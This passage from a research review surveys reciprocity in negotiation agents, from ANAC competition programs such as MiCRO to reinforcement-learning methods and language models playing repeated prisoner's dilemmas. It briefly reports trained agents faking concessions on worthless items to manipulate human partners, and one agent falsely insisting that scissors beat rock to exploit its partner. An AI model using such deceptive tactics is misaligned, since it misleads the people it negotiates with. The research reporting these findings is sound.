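The more elaborate Nice Tit for Tat Agent, which Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker entered in 2011, mirrors the opponent's progress towards the Nash point, where the product of the two sides' scores is highest. To estimate that point, it updates a model of the opponent's preferences, using Bayesian learning to infer which preferences best explain the offers so far. After deciding how far to concede, it looks among the deals that would give it the corresponding score for one that should also score highly for the opponent, according to the model.

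The calculation is sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose the Nash point is worth 0.8 to the agent, and the opponent opened with an offer worth 0.3 and now offers 0.6. The opponent has come 60% of the way to the Nash point, so the agent covers 60% of the distance from 1 to 0.8 and asks for a deal worth 0.88. If an error in the model puts the Nash point at 0.9, the same offer is only 50% of the way there, and the agent asks for 0.95, conceding 0.05 instead of 0.12.

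The agent also departs from strict tit-for-tat. According to Baarslag and colleagues' account of the competition, the agent doesn't retaliate when a new offer is worse for it than the last one. It treats the offer as a mistake by the opponent and waits for a better one. It makes larger concessions when time is running out.

Nice Tit for Tat came seventh of eighteen in the qualifying round and seventh of eight in the final. Its average score in the final was 0.678, compared with 0.749 for the winner, HardHeaded. The programs in fourth to sixth place scored 0.680 or 0.681, not significantly different from Nice Tit for Tat's score. Nice Tit for Tat had the lowest score of any finalist in two scenarios, planning a trip to Amsterdam and selling a car, although each allowed deals that were very good for both sides. In the car sale it averaged 0.786, while HardHeaded averaged 0.958.

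The runner-up, Gahboninho, did almost the opposite of tit-for-tat. It began by testing whether its opponent would concede, and the more the opponent conceded, the more competitive it became. If the opponent was more stubborn than Gahboninho, Gahboninho conceded to avoid ending without a deal. It won the qualifying round and scored 0.740 in the final.

In their own description of Nice Tit for Tat, Baarslag and colleagues say that it was the only agent in the tournament to match its opponents' behaviour, and that it missed the top places because it did not exploit conceders enough. The published measurements of the 2011 finalists don't support the claim about matching. Nice Tit for Tat had a concession rate of 0.169 against the conceder and 0.876 against the hardliner, which is an inverter's pattern. The analysis that Baarslag and colleagues cite for the claim was of a different agent, Simple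 Nice Tit for Tat.

The agent's design may explain the difference. An agent that stops conceding at a Nash point worth 0.8 to itself has a low concession rate even after fully reciprocating. Its extra concessions near the deadline raise its rate against a hardliner. The result in the final is therefore weak evidence about how well strict matching would have done.

### Answering with the smallest possible step

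*An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (de Jonge, 2022) presents a simpler reciprocal program called MiCRO ("Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers"). Before the talks begin, MiCRO lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself. On each turn, it proposes the next deal on its list if it has made no more different offers than its opponent. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers at random. It never goes below its reservation value, the score it would get without a deal, and it accepts any offer at least as good as the lowest it is currently willing to make.

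Suppose two sellers, one using MiCRO and the other absolute matching, both open at 200, and prices can be any whole number.

| Buyer's offer | Absolute matcher's reply | MiCRO's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 199 |
| 130 | 170 | 198 |
| 130 again | 170 | 198, 199 or 200 |
| 131 | 169 | 197 |

MiCRO lowers its price by 1 whether the buyer has raised the offer by 30 or by 1. It therefore fails the test that a larger concession should bring a larger one in return, but it stops conceding when the other side stops and resumes when the other side does. De Jonge ignores the size of concessions because the opponent's preferences are hidden. For the same reason, MiCRO counts any new offer as a concession, even if it is worse for MiCRO than the last one.

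MiCRO also avoids the stalemate between two strict matchers. It makes a new offer when both sides have made the same number of new offers, so one of two MiCRO agents will always go first. If one of them repeats an offer by mistake, they keep conceding afterwards, whereas two absolute matchers would never concede again.

MiCRO is hard to exploit because it moves down its list only when its opponent proposes a new deal. To make a hundred different offers, the opponent must go at least a hundred places down its own list.

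De Jonge ran MiCRO against leading programs from four earlier competitions. The table shows average scores with and without matches in which a program played a copy of itself.

| Year of the rival programs | MiCRO, with self-play | Best rival, with self-play | MiCRO, without | Best rival, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.689 | 0.66 | 0.663 | 0.66 |
| 2013 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
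| 2019 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

MiCRO came first or tied for first in every comparison, although most of the margins were small. The comparisons also differed from the negotiations that the 2018 and 2019 programs were designed for, which involved more than two parties in 2018 and incomplete information about a program's own preferences in 2019. Still, MiCRO achieved these results without modeling its opponents or learning, while many successful ANAC programs did one or both.

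MiCRO scored more than its opponent in 12 of the 13 pairings with other programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat can only tie its opponent or finish slightly behind. MiCRO can outscore its opponent because it may receive large concessions and return only small ones.

### Two ways to judge the same programs

MiCRO also entered the 2022 competition, whose results Renting (2025) analysed in detail in *Learning in automated negotiation*. Nineteen programs took part, and each pair met 50 times. Each meeting had a new, randomly generated scenario and a 60-second limit. The programs knew their opponents' names and could keep records of earlier meetings, so the bargaining was repeated in both senses.

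Some programs used these records in ways contrary to reciprocity. SuperAgent noted how good an opponent's offers had been at each stage of earlier talks and demanded at least that much in later ones, so generous opponents faced higher demands. Tjaronchery10Agent refused to concede in its first few meetings with an opponent and softened slightly if that failed. Some programs benefited from memory. DreamTeam109Agent, which adjusted which offers it would accept from each opponent, came third when Renting reran the competition, but 17th when the programs' records were erased after every negotiation.

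MiCRO kept no records. It came tenth in the rerun, with an average score of 0.640, compared with 0.739 for the leader, ChargingBoul. Renting then asked which program two people would choose if each had to pick one to bargain for them and knew how every pair of programs performed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither person can gain by switching alone. (It is a different idea from the Nash point, though both are named after the mathematician John Nash.)

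When two people both choose MiCRO, they are in equilibrium, because neither can score higher by switching to another program. Each scores 0.820, and the best score any other program got against MiCRO was 0.764. ChargingBoul is not in equilibrium with itself, because two people who choose it score 0.809 each and either could get 0.822 by switching to MiCRO. SuperAgent was also in equilibrium with itself, but at a lower score of 0.767. De Jonge had also found that MiCRO was in equilibrium with itself against each of the four earlier groups of programs. Tit-for-tat is likewise in equilibrium with itself in the prisoner's dilemma when another round is likely enough.

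The two methods disagree because they weight the opponents differently. An average weights every opponent equally, including programs few people would choose after seeing the results. An equilibrium depends on how a program does against the programs a rational opponent would choose. Renting suggests that learning is most useful against weaker programs that can be exploited, and that MiCRO fails to exploit such programs, fails to reach deals with them, or both.

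Renting's figures suggest that MiCRO scored lower than ChargingBoul mainly because of failed deals. Against the four programs that left their opponents with the highest average scores, MiCRO averaged 0.905 and ChargingBoul 0.900, so MiCRO exploited soft opponents just as well. Against the five other programs that most often failed to reach a deal, MiCRO averaged only 0.31 to ChargingBoul's 0.56. Scores against those five account for nearly three-quarters of the difference between the two programs' totals. When MiCRO met one of them, ProcrastinAgent, both sides averaged about 0.1 or less, so most of their talks must have failed. Like a strict matcher, MiCRO often gets nothing from a stubborn opponent when a program willing to give way would have got something.

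Neither method settles which program is best. Renting ranked the entrants in all 524,268 possible groups of two or more, and every program came first in at least some groups. The equilibria also depend on which programs entered, and they assume that both people are perfectly rational and know all the scores. MiCRO can also do well on averages. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that it came second of 15 in the 2023 competition.

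### Reciprocity among three parties

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to talks among three or more parties, in which a deal needs everyone's consent. Their version matches the opponent that has made the fewest new offers. If it matched the one that had made the most, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third party conceded nothing and benefited from both agents' concessions.

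This can cause a deadlock. If one agent accepts an offer instead of making a new one, but the third party rejects it, the accepting agent's count does not rise. The others then wait for it to concede, and all three can repeat the same moves until time runs out. The researchers solved this by counting each newly accepted offer as a concession too.

They tested the new version in groups of three with the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, using ten scenarios from 2015.

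| Program | Average score | Talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 (2018 winner) | 0.805 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017 winner) | 0.796 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015 winner) | 0.758 | 99.0% |

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues caution that MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. Three MiCRO agents were in equilibrium and scored 0.837 each, while three copies of PonPoko, also in equilibrium, scored 0.746 each.

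### Whether the scenarios are too easy

De Jonge designed MiCRO to show that the scenarios in the early competitions, which researchers still widely use to test new programs, are too simple. Two MiCRO agents work down their lists until they reach a deal that both will accept. The deal they reach depends on how many possible deals there are at each level, which may have nothing to do with fairness. If a price can be any whole number from 100 to 200, they meet at 150. If prices below 150 can only be multiples of 10, the buyer gets through the low prices in fewer steps, and they settle at about 172.

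In the competition scenarios, however, this method usually leads to a good compromise. De Jonge calculated the lowest scores that two MiCRO agents would accept from each other in 35 scenarios from 2012 and 2013. In 29 of them, both scores were within 0.1 of what the two sides would get at the Nash point. De Jonge sees no obvious reason for this, but it means a program can do well in these scenarios without learning anything about its opponent. De Jonge therefore recommends testing new programs on harder scenarios, or at least comparing them with MiCRO.

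The random scenarios of 2022 were only somewhat harder in this respect. In about a third of them, two MiCRO agents would agree on the deal with the highest combined score. Renting expected that third to favour MiCRO, but all the programs did better in those scenarios, and the ranking hardly changed. So an unusually convenient set of scenarios doesn't seem to explain MiCRO's results in that competition.

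De Jonge does not recommend MiCRO for practical use or for negotiating with people. It depends on exchanging offers very quickly, and its negotiations in 2022 averaged 4,620 offers. A human buyer who made six different offers to the MiCRO seller in the earlier example would lower the price only from 200 to 194.

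## Agents that learn to bargain by trial and reward

MiCRO answers concessions with concessions because de Jonge wrote that rule into it. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn any such rule from rewards. It starts with a policy, which sets the probability of each move in each situation, and training shifts the policy towards moves that earned more reward. Later rewards usually count too, but a discount factor shrinks them slightly for each step of delay. Researchers have trained agents this way to play the prisoner's dilemma and to haggle, and only some of these agents learned to reciprocate.

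### When cooperation pays a learner

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 points and the other loses none. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does.

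Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p* after the player has cooperated, and with probability *q* after the player has defected. Cooperating now raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by *p* − *q*, which is worth 2(*p* − *q*) points one round later. If *w* is the discount factor, cooperation pays when

2*w*(*p* − *q*) > 1.

Foerster and colleagues set *w* at 0.96, so *p* has to exceed *q* by about 0.52. The difference is 1 against tit-for-tat, well above that threshold, so cooperating brings more reward than defecting. It is 0 against a partner that ignores the player's moves, so the player learns to defect even if that partner always cooperates.

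Two agents that learn independently tend to end up defecting. At the start both choose more or less at random, so neither responds much to the other, and defection earns more. Once both defect regularly, cooperation earns even less. In 50 training runs, independent learners averaged −1.98 points a round, almost exactly the result of constant defection. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sandholm and Crites found the same tendency in 1996 with a different learning method.

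Either agent could escape mutual defection by retaliating against defection and rewarding cooperation, since its partner would then learn to cooperate. But an independent learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, so it doesn't account for a benefit that comes only after that policy changes.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues changed this calculation. Their method, LOLA, is short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". A LOLA agent estimates how its partner's policy will shift in the next learning step, and adjusts its own policy to do well against the shifted version. If each policy is a single number, *x* for the agent and *y* for the partner, and *V* and *U* are their expected total rewards, the agent changes *x* by

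*δ* × ∂*V*/∂*x* + *δη* × ∂*V*/∂*y* × ∂²*U*/∂*x*∂*y*.

An independent learner uses only the part before the plus sign, which is the direct effect of its policy on its own reward. In the added part, ∂*V*/∂*y* is how much the agent would gain if the partner's policy shifted, and ∂²*U*/∂*x*∂*y* is how far the agent can shift that policy by changing what the partner finds rewarding. The constants *δ* and *η* set the size of the two agents' learning steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains when its partner cooperates more, and it can encourage this by widening the gap between *p* and *q*, so the added part pushes the agent towards reciprocity.

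Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so researchers can read the agent's reactions directly from it. By Foerster and colleagues' measure, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0% and averaged −1.06 points a round. Independent learners scored 20.8% on the same measure, presumably because constant defection matches tit-for-tat whenever the partner has just defected. When the agents had to estimate the effects of their policies from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, LOLA's figure fell to 66.4%.

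At least in this game, an agent also does better with LOLA, whether its partner uses LOLA or learns independently. Two independent learners got about −1.99 each. When one of them switched to LOLA, it got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54. When both used LOLA, they got −1.04 each.

However, a LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *LOQA* (2024) lists several revisions that tried to fix such faults. LOLA also needs access to the partner's policy, or a good estimate of it. In a game about collecting coloured coins, LOLA agents with access to the partner's policy took about 80% of their coins in their own colour, which is the cooperative choice, but only about 60% when they had to infer the policy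 from the partner's moves.

### Advantage alignment and the splitting games

Duque and colleagues found a simpler way to get a similar effect. Their method, advantage alignment, relies on a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better a move is for a player than that player's average prospects in the same situation. Ordinary learning makes a move more likely when its advantage to the agent is positive. Advantage alignment adds another term, proportional to

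(the agent's past advantages, added up with a discount) × (the partner's advantage from the current move).

The sign of this product determines what the added term does:

| How the agent has fared so far | Moves that help the partner | Moves that hurt the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | become more likely | become less likely |
| Worse than expected | become less likely | become more likely |

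This term is close to a statement of reciprocity, so the reciprocity was at least partly programmed. But Duque and colleagues derived the term from the assumption that the partner favours moves with a higher expected return for itself, and they proved that LOLA's added term has a similar form.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents' cooperation rates after each outcome were close to those of tit-for-tat. The agents also played a considerably modified negotiation game. In the original game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide some items, each knows only its own values, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In the new version, the values are public, both agents submit a single claim at the same time, and a formula always divides the items, so neither side makes concessions and the talks can't fail. The game is repeated in that the agents make many deals with the same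 partner, but it resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than haggling.

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning claimed as much of everything as they could. Agents rewarded for the pair's combined score cooperated with each other, but kept cooperating when a greedy partner took advantage of them. Agents trained with advantage alignment cooperated with each other and resisted a partner that was always greedy. In a sample game from Duque and colleagues, however, these agents began with greedy claims and gradually became cooperative, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates from the start.

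Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied the method to language models. In their main game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Privately dealt hands of rock, paper or scissors determine which player values each coin at 10 points and which at 1. The players exchange a message and then submit their claims. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, and each player averages 27.5 points a round over time. If the player with the lower value always claims nothing, both average 50.

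| Pair of trained agents | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Two agents rewarded for their own score | 27.5 each |
| Two agents rewarded for the combined score | 49.9 each |
| Combined-score agent and own-score agent | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two advantage-alignment agents | 41.6 each |
| Advantage-alignment agent and combined-score agent | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage-alignment agent and own-score agent | 26.2 and 30.0 |

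The agents rewarded for their own score told each other honestly which hand they held, then claimed all the coins. Several families of language model became greedy players in this way, including some that had been fairly cooperative before training. The advantage-alignment agents gave up much less to a greedy partner than the combined-score agents did. The advantage-alignment agents also exploited partners that always cooperated, which tit-for-tat never does.

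These scores show indirectly that the agents responded to their partners. Piche and colleagues also print a game in which one agent answers a greedy claim with another, then cooperates again two rounds later, after its partner has done so. However, the method was unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a model from another family broke down.

Their best evidence about training partners comes from an experiment in which the partner did not learn. A new agent, rewarded only for its own score, trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and learned to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. When the partner was instead an advantage-alignment agent, a new agent with the same learning method and kind of reward learned to cooperate. The partner's reactions determined which behavior the new agent learned, as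 the inequality predicts.

Learning to cooperate with a reciprocator teaches an agent only part of tit-for-tat. Always cooperating earns just as much from such a partner, so the agent has no reason to learn to retaliate unless it also meets greedy partners. Variety in training mattered for the advantage-alignment agents, which normally played some of their games against older versions of themselves. Without those games, they became greedy in one of the two splitting games, though not in Trust-and-Split.

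### What a seller's reactions teach a buyer

An agent may not learn reciprocity from a responsive partner within a single negotiation. Suppose a buyer who would pay up to 180 opens at 100 and has ten rounds to bargain. The table shows the buyer's gain from each of two policies against three sellers.

| Seller | Buyer stays at 100 until the seller stops | Buyer rises by 10 each turn |
|---|---|---|
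| Comes down from 200 to 120 in steps of 10, whatever the buyer does | pays 120, gains 60 | pays 150, gains 30 |
| Opens at 200 and matches each concession | no deal if the buyer never moves | pays 150, gains 30 |
| Never moves from 170 | no deal if the buyer never moves | pays 170, gains 10 |

A buyer learns to wait if it trains only with the first seller, and to concede if it trains only with the matching seller. If it meets all three and cannot tell them apart beforehand, its most profitable policy is to hold its offer while the seller keeps lowering its price and to concede when the seller stops, which is the reverse of tit-for-tat. Refusing to concede to a hardliner is profitable only if it changes what the hardliner does later, in the same negotiation or in another one.

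Chang varied the training partner in roughly this way, using neural networks that bargained with numbers alone. The networks learned to exploit opponents whose concessions depended on time, and to cooperate with opponents that responded to behaviour, including tit-for-tat agents. This supports the idea that training partners shape the result. But the networks were not simply matching concessions, since they would then have rewarded the time-based opponents for conceding.

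### "Deal or No Deal"

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English. Two players divided a few books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points in total to each player, but neither could see how the other valued the items, and both scored 0 if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but compromised too readily.

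They then trained a copy of the imitator further by reinforcement learning, with its own score as the reward. Its partner was the original imitator, which they kept fixed because the language stopped resembling English when both sides learned. In another version, before sending each message, the agent also simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidates.

| Agent | Score against the imitator | Deals with the imitator | Score against people | Deals with people |
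|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 88% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 77% |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 to 4.2 | 90% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67% |
| Reward-trained, with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57% |

The agent's own score comes first in each pair, and failed talks count as 0. The trained agents often repeated the same demand in different words. This worked well on the imitator, which tended to give in, but people often chose no deal instead. The agents had learned the behavior that the table of sellers would predict for a buyer that trains with a soft partner, and nothing in their training taught them that a person might retaliate by leaving.

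Some of the agents also learned to fake concessions. In one conversation, the agent valued only the two hats, but first asked for the hats and all four books in exchange for the ball. When the person refused, it dropped its demand for the books and got both hats, for a perfect score of 10. The books were worthless to the agent, so this was not a real concession. The tactic works only if the other side responds to apparent concessions, so the agent may have been exploiting human reciprocity without reciprocating itself. Lewis and colleagues reported scores, deals and the length of conversations, but did not measure how the agents' offers changed after a real concession from the other side.

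### Language models trained to trade

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* studies negotiations of up to ten rounds over the price of ordinary goods, in which neither side knows the other's limit. The researchers first trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen3 models against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller.

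The agent could earn a reward of up to 2.5 points. Up to 1 point came from its share of the gains from trade, and it earned nothing for this part if the negotiation failed. It could also earn up to half a point each for valid messages, working commands and consistency. It lost some of the consistency points if it accepted a deal worse than one it had refused, or if it proposed terms worse for the opponent than some the opponent had already rejected. The second penalty discourages the agent from withdrawing a concession, which is one way a bargainer can retaliate.

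These are the larger model's results against GPT-4.1 when a bargaining zone existed. The last column is the product of the other two, so failed talks count as zero.

| Role and stage of training | Talks ending in a deal | Share of gains in completed deals | Average share over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, untrained | 97% | 23% | 23% |
| Buyer, after imitation | 72% | 45% | 32% |
| Buyer, after reinforcement learning | 96% | 22% | 21% |
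| Seller, untrained | 97% | 39% | 38% |
| Seller, after imitation | 49% | 58% | 29% |
| Seller, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% | 40% |

After imitation training, the model held out for better terms, but reinforcement learning undid this. The researchers attribute the change to the trading reward, which a model can earn by closing a deal but never by walking away. That explanation fits the seller, whose average share rose from 29% to 40%, but not the buyer, who would have earned more by continuing to hold out. The smaller model's average share also fell in both roles. The rewards for valid commands and consistent offers may have outweighed these losses. Talks that grew too long for the model to process also scored zero, which favored finishing quickly.

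These results don't show whether the trained models reciprocated concessions. The researchers calculated concession rates for several untrained models, but for the trained ones they report deals, shares and violated limits. A model that reaches a deal in 99% of its negotiations might be matching its opponent's concessions or giving in.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes in more detail how offers changed during training. The learner was a buyer. The seller was a fixed copy of the same language model, and software blocked any sale below cost. The reward was the buyer's share of the gains from trade. A failed negotiation earned 0, and offering more than the budget carried a one-point penalty.

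At first the buyer made opening offers close to its budget. Within 12 rounds of training it had learned to open very low, and over the next eight rounds the talks often ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers somewhat, and more talks succeeded. From about the thirtieth round it opened lower again, but about 90% of the talks still ended in a deal, after longer conversations. The researchers credit improved persuasion, though the buyer may also have learned how long this particular seller would hold out. It still kept some of its advantage against an unfamiliar seller, GPT-5.4, earning an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.77 against the usual seller.

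In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56. Before training, it opened at $50 and soon went up to $56. After training, it offered $10, $25 and then $30, and bought the item for $30. It had learned to start low and make smaller concessions as it went, raising its offer by $15 and then by $5. The example doesn't show whether the buyer was responding to the seller, because nobody repeated the talks with a seller that conceded differently.

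The researchers came closest to such a test when they instructed the seller to refuse nearly every offer. The buyer's average reward fell to 0.12. If most of those talks ended in a deal, the buyer must have paid close to its limit, conceding where tit-for-tat requires it to hold firm. If most of them failed, the buyer may have held firm. The paper reports that the buyer got 13% of the gains and defines this share over completed deals only, which suggests that the buyer conceded. But in the test with GPT-5.4, the same measure equals the average reward even though a quarter of the talks failed, so it may include failed talks after all. The buyer's offers after each refusal would show whether it conceded.

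## Language models in repeated games of cooperation and defection

Since 2023, researchers have had language models play Axelrod's game without training them for it. A prompt gives the payoffs and the moves so far, and the model picks one of two options. The experimenter then adds the result to the record and prompts the model again.

### Early models and current ones

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play short repeated games and found that they did particularly well in the prisoner's dilemma family, which rewards self-interest. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 always defected after the other player defected once, even if that player later cooperated. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger, and James Friedman's program followed it in Axelrod's first tournament.

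*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 over 100 rounds against opponents that moved at random. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were slow to retaliate when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. A random opponent never responds to what a player does, so constant defection scores best and forgiveness brings no benefit. The experiment therefore shows how forgiving the models were, but not whether they could build cooperation with a partner that reciprocates.

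Current models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A result for one model may not hold for its successor. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

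These rates are weak evidence of reciprocity, because a tit-for-tat player's overall cooperation rate depends on its opponents. In a ten-round game, it cooperates ten times with a steady cooperator and once with a steady defector. Affonso's models played one another and also fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and permanent defection.

The last round is more informative because tit-for-tat doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. It cooperates in round 10 if its partner cooperated in round 9. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Tit-for-tat can't produce Gemini's sudden change, which resembles a bargainer's response to a deadline.

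### Reciprocity or habit

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) measures reciprocity as the probability that a player cooperates after its partner cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner defects. This difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who always cooperates or always defects.

The measure works for rules that look only at the partner's last move, but it can mislead when a player also tends to repeat itself. Suppose a player always repeats its own last move, and it and its partner both cooperate throughout one game and both defect throughout another. Each of its moves matches its partner's previous move, so it scores a perfect 1 without responding to its partner at all. Affonso also measures reciprocation and forgiveness by the partner's last move alone, so those figures have the same weakness.

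To separate the two effects, researchers need the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round:

- *a*, after both players cooperated
- *b*, after the player cooperated and the partner defected
- *c*, after the player defected and the partner cooperated
- *d*, after both defected

Reciprocity is the effect of changing the partner's last move while holding the player's own move fixed, averaged over the player's two possible moves:

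reciprocity = ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*))/2.

Habit is the effect of changing the player's own last move while holding the partner's fixed:

habit = ((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*))/2.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Reciprocity | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
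| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift scores 0 on both quantities even though it responds to its partner, because the direction of its response depends on its own last move. A third quantity, the interaction between the two players' last moves, captures this rule.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, applied this split to five commercial models. Each model played ten-round games against copies of itself, 10,000 games in all. The prompts, in five languages, presented the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. They also multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't change the incentives.

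| Model | Reciprocity | Habit | Shortcut, *c* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | −0.40 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.84 |

Habit outweighed reciprocity in all five models, though only narrowly in Claude. Qwen3's reciprocity was slightly negative, meaning that it cooperated a little more after the other player defected than after the other player cooperated, with its own last move held fixed.

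The last column shows why a common shortcut for measuring reciprocity is misleading. The shortcut uses only rounds in which the players made different moves. It takes how often a player cooperates after defecting against a cooperator (*c*) and subtracts how often it cooperates after the other player defected against it (*b*). Tit-for-tat gets a perfect score of 1. But *c* − *b* equals reciprocity minus habit, so a player that reciprocates still gets a negative score if its habit is stronger. This makes all five models look as if they reward defection and punish cooperation, when four of them do the opposite.

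"Habit" may be a misleading word for some of what Han and colleagues measured. Suppose a model cooperates in every round under one instruction and defects in every round under the other. In the combined data, cooperation always follows cooperation and defection always follows defection, so measured habit is 1, although the instruction determined every move. Qwen3 comes close to this. Oddly, it cooperated more when told that it was selfish, by 68 percentage points at ordinary payoffs and 91 at the smallest. Whether the cause is habit or the instruction, a model that repeats one move for a whole game is not reciprocating.

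Han and colleagues also compared each player's ten moves with four well-known rules. Including a sixth model, they had 24,000 of these ten-move records and labelled 2,277 of them tit-for-tat. But in 94.6% of those, the play fitted none of the four rules, and tit-for-tat was only the nearest match. About 120 records fitted tit-for-tat and none of the other three rules. Models may have followed tit-for-tat in more records than that, because unbroken mutual cooperation fits always cooperating and win-stay, lose-shift just as well as it fits tit-for-tat.

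### Evolutionary tournaments

Copies of one model may give each other little to react to. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested models against more varied opponents. Six of their seven tournaments began with two copies each of two language models and ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. These players faced each other in matches of unpredictable length, and after each phase, strategies that had scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. The main models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the seventh tournament, these two and Claude 3 Haiku played one another, a random player and a program that used Bayesian inference to guess its opponent's strategy.

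The researchers published all four probabilities of cooperating, from which one can calculate reciprocity and habit. These probabilities come from games in which each round had a 10% chance of being the last.

| Tournament and model | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Reciprocity | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly programs: GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Mostly programs: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
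| Mostly models: GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Mostly models: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Mostly models: Claude 3 Haiku | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Reciprocity is higher here than in Han and colleagues' games, and usually exceeds habit. The models, prompts and opponents all differed, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered, but it does show that habit does not always dominate when a language model plays the game. Some of the reciprocity in the table may come from the models judging the opponent over many rounds instead of responding to its last move.

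The models still did not follow tit-for-tat closely, and column *c* shows where they departed from it. A tit-for-tat player copies its partner's last move, so it always cooperates after defecting against a partner that cooperated. Gemini cooperated in that situation only 20% of the time in the first tournament. It cooperated reliably after mutual cooperation and rarely otherwise, which is close to grim trigger.

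The same figures measure three of the properties to which Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success. Column *a* measures niceness, and these models almost never broke off mutual cooperation. Retaliation is the drop from *a* to *b*, which was 0.96 for Gemini in the first tournament and 0.36 for Claude in the last. Forgiveness is *b*. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after 63% of defections, far more than the one in three that a generous tit-for-tat player can safely forgive. If it kept to these rates against a permanent defector, it would cooperate in about 51% of rounds, and the defector would average 3.06 points a round, slightly more than it would get from mutual cooperation. The defector would average only 1.94 against GPT-4o mini and 1.57 against Gemini. Claude would probably forgive a permanent defector less often, since its rate comes from games against mostly cooperative opponents.

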